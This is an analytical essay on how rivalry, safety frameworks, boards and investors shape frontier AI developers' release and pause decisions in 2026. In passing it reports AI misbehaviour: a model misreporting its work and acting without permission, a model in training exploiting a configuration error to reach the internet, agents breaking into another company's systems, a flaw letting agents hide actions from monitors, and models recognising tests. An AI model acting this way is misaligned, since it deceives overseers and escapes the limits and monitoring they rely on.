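Competition should help to prevent AI failures that hurt the developer's own customers, such as data leaks, because the developer is then in a similar position to the plant owner. Developers are more like the garage when the harm falls on strangers and the safeguards inconvenience paying customers. The garage comparison is inexact, because most people who want a less restrictive model have harmless reasons, whereas every wrongly passed car pollutes.

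Customers can compare how well models write code much more easily than they can compare rare dangers. Independent auditors could help, but the evidence on ratings and inspections applies even more directly to auditors than to developers. Under the Illinois law, large developers will hire their own auditors, and an auditor who reports too many problems could lose next year's contract. If many auditors compete, a developer could look for a lenient one. Assigning auditors to developers would remove auditors' incentive to be lenient without reducing the number of auditors or developers.

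Inspection is weaker in AI than in nuclear power, especially under the American state laws, under which nobody can stop a dangerous release. New York's garages show that inspectors aren't enough if cheating is easy. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits and revoked 66 licences, yet competition was still raising pass rates. Competition had almost no effect on cars that took a test that was harder to game, which suggests that such tests can protect safety even in a crowded market. AI developers and regulators don't yet have a comparable test, because frontier models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

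A developer can lose a lot from a failure if it has to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, especially when customers can switch to a competitor. A company that has published its model's weights doesn't risk losing a service in this way, although it may still face lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

The nuclear comparison is weakest for catastrophes. A faulty pump can close a reactor for a month and may also be an early step towards a meltdown, so an owner who wants to avoid closures has a reason to fix it. But an AI model can work perfectly for every paying customer and still help somebody make a weapon.

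## How frontier developers have decided on releases

Developers have held back several models since 2019, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and Google once reversed a cautious decision within weeks of a competitor's release. These decisions have no comparison group, so nobody can observe what OpenAI, for example, would have done in 2026 with no rivals or with many more. Much of the evidence also comes from the developers, who choose which tests and delays to announce, and a company that worried about a model but released it anyway has little reason to say so. Still, the timing of a decision, who made it and what the developer gave up give some idea of whether rivals, evidence of danger, the law or concern for reputation influenced it.

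### From GPT-2 to shorter tests

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers outside the company had published their own copy. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it wasn't selling GPT-2 and no competitor was about to take its customers.

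Google had a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but didn't open it to the general public, partly because executives worried that its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ten weeks later Google announced another chatbot, Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023. Google's technology can't have changed much in ten weeks, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence that a rival's release can change a developer's decision about whether to release.

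Even here, competition may not be the whole explanation. Google could also see from ChatGPT that most people kept using a chatbot that sometimes made things up. In Choi and colleagues' model of release dates, a company can learn from a rival's release in this way, so Google may have hurried partly because it now thought the risk was smaller. But the risk was still significant, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error.

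OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had only about a week to safety-test GPT-4o, and The Decoder mentions further reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its reviews considerably since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can now improve models more often, with less new training each time, and therefore needs automated tests that can keep up. Automated tests might find as much in a week as people used to find in months. But the economic models also predict shorter tests when rivals get closer, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell which explanation is right.

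### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made part of their safety frameworks depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and using AI to improve AI. A model reaches the *High* level if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the *Critical* level if it creates a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

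OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm what the other developer has done and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause as soon as OpenAI published it.

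The clause allows OpenAI to move towards the least careful company that has a dangerous model. Suppose one could rate safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's were at 90. If the least careful rival were at 40, OpenAI could go down to just above 40, provided the total risk hardly rose. If rivals' ratings were spread evenly at random, the lowest of N rivals would average

100 / (N + 1)

This figure is 50 with one rival, 25 with three and about 2 with forty. Only rivals with dangerous models count, so small companies with weak models don't affect it. The clause protects people better when few companies can build dangerous models, or when a law stops the least careful companies from releasing them.

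Rivals can also affect OpenAI's standard without any announcement. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have already released. A model that would otherwise seem too dangerous may seem acceptable if a similar one is already on sale. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

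At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI hadn't written that standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The halt has the same problem, because OpenAI writes the standard it must meet to resume development.

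Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. In a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it dropped the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

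The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For example, one threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to build a new biological weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more of the likely routes to such a weapon and to advise governments on detecting them. It thinks adequate protection would make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards, and it recommends that standard to the industry without promising to meet it.

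Some of Anthropic's commitments still depend on what its competitors do. It will try to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

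Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, say their first reaction to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was rather negative, though they point out that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has replaced firm limits with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He still prefers this to keeping a promise on paper and quietly breaking it just before a release.

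Whether Anthropic was right depends on whether a lone pause makes the world less safe. In Gan's model of three racing developers, restraint by one reduces the chance of catastrophe, though by much less than a rule that applied to all three. But all three developers spend the same share of their compute on safety, so the model doesn't cover the case Anthropic describes, in which the developer that pauses is the most careful one. Anthropic's argument would also be convenient for any developer that wanted to keep going, since each can think of itself as the careful one.

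### What developers held back in 2026

The table lists the main decisions to restrict or delay a model in 2026.

| Decision | Stated reason | What else may have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | Publicity and goodwill among large organisations |
| June: Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | A US government order | Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality |
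| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Astra's possible hacking ability and unauthorised actions by its AI agents | Public and political scrutiny |
| September: OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | Tests that put the model at the Critical level | The same scrutiny |
| September: Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security | Meta gave few details |
| September: OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | Previous incidents |
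| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and acting without permission in tests | Customers dislike both |
| November: Anthropic delays training its next model | A higher standard of safety | Its campaign for new laws |

Mythos Preview is the most convincing case of a company giving up an advantage by delaying a release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. The public release of Fable 5 in June is harder to interpret. By then Anthropic had better filters, but OpenAI also had a model with similar hacking ability. Both were reasons to release, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

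The government decided to suspend Fable 5 because the model's safeguards had reportedly been bypassed, and Anthropic chose only how to comply. The suspension therefore isn't evidence that a leading developer will voluntarily withdraw a profitable model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

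In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It had found that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking, and its agents had recently broken into another company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite its framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, so a rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips.

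On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only selected customers get more access. The framework's halt rule had therefore lasted weeks at most, although OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards first. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI had expected to update before a model reached this level.

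OpenAI widened access to hacking tools again on 5 November. It gave a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to offer it to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that it also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If these figures are right, keeping the model from defenders would have had a real downside. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, but OpenAI already had a similar programme for a less capable model, so we can't tell how much it copied from Anthropic.

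OpenAI stopped training again after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings three weeks after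 training resumed.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before training resumed. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that the model was due in October and did difficult tasks better than earlier models. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls this a delay, while Zeff reports that OpenAI would drop the model and concentrate on making later, more capable ones safer.

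Evidence of danger seems to have influenced this decision. OpenAI delayed a better product while the lead was changing hands every few weeks. But businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so the delay partly served OpenAI's commercial interest. We can infer less from this case about what a developer would do with a model that was perfectly reliable for customers but dangerous to everyone else. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before a White House meeting on AI, when a cautious reputation was useful.

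OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such documents slow releases. The idea of a safety case comes from aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes a full one as something to work towards.

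No particular incident led Anthropic to delay the start of pre-training from November to January, and the company said it might wait longer. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each more capable model before using it to help build better ones. It held back the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays costly.

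The Tech Trenches article, by a critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when the work is finished. It adds that Anthropic kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But in October Anthropic had told prospective investors that it had delayed training by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the critic believes there was some delay.

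Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that caution increases a company's share price.

Amodei thinks reputation can make careful behaviour spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. His account is specific about how competition for staff could improve safety, but he gives no figures and has a strong interest in believing it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing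 the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. He also objects that a company that races to the frontier to set an example makes others race too.

Developers' written promises were rather poor predictors of these decisions. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it then kept Mythos from the public until June and delayed training in November. In September, OpenAI still had a halt rule, but it released Astra within days of concluding that the rule's threshold had been reached. Incidents and bad test results seem to have influenced decisions more than the policies did, at least at OpenAI, where most of the pauses came soon after something had gone wrong. A developer that waits for an incident before pausing can correct small failures, but it may not be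 able to recover from a catastrophe.

### How long one company's restraint lasts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a 32-step simulated cyberattack. Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so by May. Anthropic's restraint therefore kept other developers from having this ability for about a month at most. The institute estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag held, an open-weight model should have reached the same level between August and November.

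How much protection this time buys depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose an organisation needs six months on average to find and fix its flaws with the new model, and is equally likely to finish in any month if it hasn't already done so. The chance that it finishes within t months is

1 − e^(−t/6)

| When attackers get the ability | Organisations already protected |
|---|---|
| After 1 month, if the second developer releases it without safeguards | 15% |
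| After 4 months, from an open-weight model | 49% |
| After 7 months, from an open-weight model | 69% |

GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, so attackers didn't get its full ability in May. OpenAI's caution mattered as much as Anthropic's. Had OpenAI released the model without safeguards, most organisations would have been exposed after a month, even if Anthropic had kept Mythos restricted all year. With both companies careful, how long attackers must wait for this level of ability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. A third careful developer wouldn't extend that wait, but a careless one near the frontier could end it early.

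The example probably makes the window look more exact than it was. Developers have models before the institute tests them, so the gap between the two companies could have been longer or shorter than a month. A simulated attack is also easier than one on a network whose owners are monitoring it. The calculation assumes that every organisation gets the restricted model on the first day, but Anthropic started with about fifty.

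Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He estimates that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. The median stay at the top of Epoch's capabilities ranking is only slightly longer, at about seven weeks. A developer can delay once by six weeks without falling far behind, but after several such delays in a row it would probably lose the lead unless others waited too.

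### Whether large or closed developers are more careful

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI training, publishes the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

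| Company | Main models | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Both | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Open | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Mostly open | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Mostly closed | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 | F | D |
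| Mistral | Mostly open | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The three developers that have held the capability lead also have the three best grades, which fits the argument that a few large companies are able to be careful. But being large and closed evidently isn't enough to earn a high grade. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, uses far more compute than most developers and keeps its best models closed, yet its score is almost the same as the 0.64 average of the four developers that mainly publish weights.

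For the five developers whose compute Epoch has estimated, a rank correlation can compare size with grade. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. With n companies and a difference d between each company's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

OpenAI ranks first by compute and second by grade, Google DeepMind ranks second and third, and Anthropic ranks third and first. Meta and xAI rank fourth and fifth on both. The squared rank differences sum to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. With only five companies, a random order would produce a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that compute and grades are related.

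The index can't separate size from openness either, because it includes no small developer that mainly sells closed models. Nor can it separate nationality from size or openness, since three of the four mainly open-weight developers are Chinese and the other is French. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful company that publishes little will get a poor grade. A large company can also pay people to write safety frameworks and answer questionnaires, whether or not these change what it releases.

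eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. They don't measure release decisions directly either. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These are the four companies with the highest scores. That may be partly because a company that never promised to pause has nothing to weaken. But nobody did well in the area called existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

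Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law. The European Commission could not enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models until August, a month after the index appeared, so Mistral's grade is weak evidence of whether those rules work. If its next grade rises much more than those of similar developers elsewhere, that would be some evidence that rules can improve a small developer's safety practices.

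## Who can overrule a developer's safety decision

Developers themselves made most of the 2026 decisions to hold back models. Companies differ a lot in who could stop a chief executive from releasing a model that colleagues thought unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic have given independent bodies some power to intervene, while Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX control the votes that choose their own supervisors. Most of the evidence comes from legal documents, which are a better guide to who has a power than to whether they would use it. OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 and Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 provide some evidence of how people act in real conflicts.

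### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had clear authority to do this. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, and investors had no vote on its board members. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

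OpenAI's board reportedly fired its chief executive partly over safety concerns, according to Fortune, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. Either way, the board had to reinstate him because employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and had the chips to continue their work. Employees also stood to lose money, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If no other company had owned enough compute, the threat to leave would have been much weaker. The board of a single merged project could therefore more easily dismiss a reckless chief executive, but also more easily ignore staff who thought the board itself was reckless.

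At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, though it owns 26% of it. That company became a *public benefit corporation* in an October 2025 reorganisation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits.

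On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has the strongest independent veto at any leading developer. However, it isn't clear that the committee has ever used it, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between the boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

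Some critics think boards like this have too much independence. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could make decisions that hurt its owner, Unilever. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in a dispute over one such decision, and the law professor Jesse Fried called the arrangement ill-considered. His objection is reasonable for an ice-cream company, but it is weaker when a decision could harm millions of people who own no shares, because investors have little reason to protect them. Still, this independence also makes bad directors hard to remove.

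### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between a trust and its seven founders. Anthropic says its legal form lets the board consider harm to outsiders when deciding whether to deploy a system, but doesn't make directors accountable to those outsiders. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help address this lack of accountability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five kinds of stock.

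| Class | Who holds it | What they can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors, currently four of seven |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

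The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him or order him to stop a release. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds that the trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain important board actions. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer decisions such as a risky release to the board, so the trustees might learn about a release too late to stop it.

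The trust has not always had a majority on the board. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have made the decision if the board had split along those lines over a release.

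The founders have one vote each on how to use their Class F share, so four of them can control it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if they can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board.

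In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. These people may have excellent judgment, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside testers to tell them whether a model was dangerous. If so, they would be more likely to share the company's errors than their formal position suggests.

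### Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and has about 60% of its shareholder votes because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors can advise him against a release, but he can replace them. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has had enough votes to defeat the proposals.

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Google DeepMind's safety framework requires an internal governance body to approve the release of a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability. This adds another reviewer, but Alphabet's management can presumably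 change who sits on the body or what it must approve.

Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought it in 2026. An outside investor in SpaceX now has to consider rockets and satellites as well as AI, so an unsafe model would determine that investor's vote only if the problem were very serious, and Musk could outvote the investor even then.

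One person at Meta, one at SpaceX and two at Alphabet can choose the boards that supervise three of the five developers with the most compute. Dividing AI among five companies may therefore still leave a few people with much of the control over decisions about it.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but public investors can't replace its board for sacrificing too much profit. They can at many listed companies, where they hold most of the economic value. Lichtenberg reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, Class A shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. The founders of Meta and Alphabet have also kept control of their companies for years after listing.

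A listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. They normally need 2% of the shares, but at a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. At the first day's closing price, 2% of Anthropic was worth more than $30 billion, so before the listing only a few very large investors could have sued. A pension fund can now do so. Courts give directors a lot of discretion in these cases, and people who own no shares still can't sue. Shareholders could also sue because they thought the company had been too careful.

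With the filing for its listing, Anthropic also published the trust agreement, which had been private, and the founders' agreement. It warns in the prospectus that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Investors who read this have less reason to complain later about a safety delay.

Employees' influence is less predictable. Employees who can sell their shares at any time can see each day what a delayed release costs them. OpenAI's employees forced a reversal in four days when a single share sale was at risk. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to accept a loss for safety, but no delay has yet reduced the share price severely enough to test this.

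### Investors who also rent out the chips

Microsoft had no seat on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023. It could still influence the outcome because it supplied OpenAI's compute, had rights to its technology and could hire its staff. Voting rights alone are therefore a poor measure of an investor's power.

In a January 2025 report, the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had combinations of revenue shares, consultation rights, some control rights and access to confidential technical or business information. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The Commission was concerned about competition and did not report that investors had a general right to approve or block model releases. But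 a developer that depends on one company for both money and chips would find it hard to ignore that company's objections.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes agreements in Anthropic's filing under which chip and cloud suppliers also lend to the company or buy its shares. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of debt in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest, or 13% for debt issued during a contractual "breach period". Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one.

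A revenue target gives a developer a reason to release a model even if nobody orders it to. If Anthropic were just short of a target when its tests found a problem, a delay would cost it the model's sales and perhaps some of Google's money too. In Madsen's study, the airlines near a profit target were the ones that seemed to cut back on safety. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could probably survive without the next instalment. But he also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Although the payments will be spread over years and revenue is growing fast, a company with commitments that large can't slow its sales for long.

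Renting chips from several suppliers protects a developer against pressure from any one of them. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Musk's company, so it could lose one supplier and keep some of its service running, whereas a developer with a single supplier could lose its entire service. The protection is limited because few companies own enough chips to replace a large supplier quickly.

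Suppliers can also make it harder for a developer to withdraw a model. Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over the compute a partner uses to run the developer's models. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in one, it could stop running the model on its own servers immediately but would need Microsoft's cooperation to withdraw it from Microsoft's service.

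### Who controls the route to users

Companies that control how people reach a model can block some of its use without owning it. They can do this for safety or to hurt a competitor, and the two cases from 2026 offer more evidence of rivalry than of concern for safety.

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI decided to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI did this because Cursor had changed owners, not because anyone had used the models dangerously, and programmers could still use the same models through other tools. OpenAI may have worried that a competitor would use Cursor to collect answers from OpenAI's models and train on them. That is a reasonable security concern, but acting on it mainly protects OpenAI's business.

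In 2025, Anthropic similarly cut most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. More of these conflicts seem likely as developers buy tools that sell their competitors' models, and customers will lose some of the choice that protects them when one developer withdraws a model.

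Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, could matter more for open-weight models, because the site's owner can take dangerous ones down. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep as many available as possible, but it also has a reason to avoid blame for a disaster. Nvidia hasn't yet faced a clear case where it had to choose between the two.

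### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. After talks collapsed, the department declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. Officials normally use that label for companies connected to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

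The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, a federal judge in California found the first designation unlawful and permanently blocked it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it retaliation. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

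Anthropic lost the second case in September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will interfere with a system, while the second covers interference by "any person". The majority therefore thought the government did not have to prove hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

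This ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same reasoning against other American suppliers whose limits conflict with its needs. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

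By 20 November neither side had given way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war or supply-chain work because Anthropic still refused to allow some uses. Freedom Bunker reports that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, which suggests Claude was hard to replace at first.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A small developer that depended on military contracts would have had much more to lose. The dispute is decent evidence that a large developer can keep a limit that a powerful customer dislikes.

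It is weaker evidence that the limit prevents the use. The Pentagon gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Suppose that each of four suppliers has an independent 50% chance of accepting a disputed term. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

With only one supplier, the figure would be 50%. A monopolist's refusal would therefore matter more, and the government would have a stronger reason to force it to comply. The government might also have the means to do so. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military and rent compute to Anthropic. If the courts had let the Pentagon forbid its contractors to do any business with Anthropic, the company could have lost most of its chips. When only a few companies own the compute, a government can apply that pressure through them.

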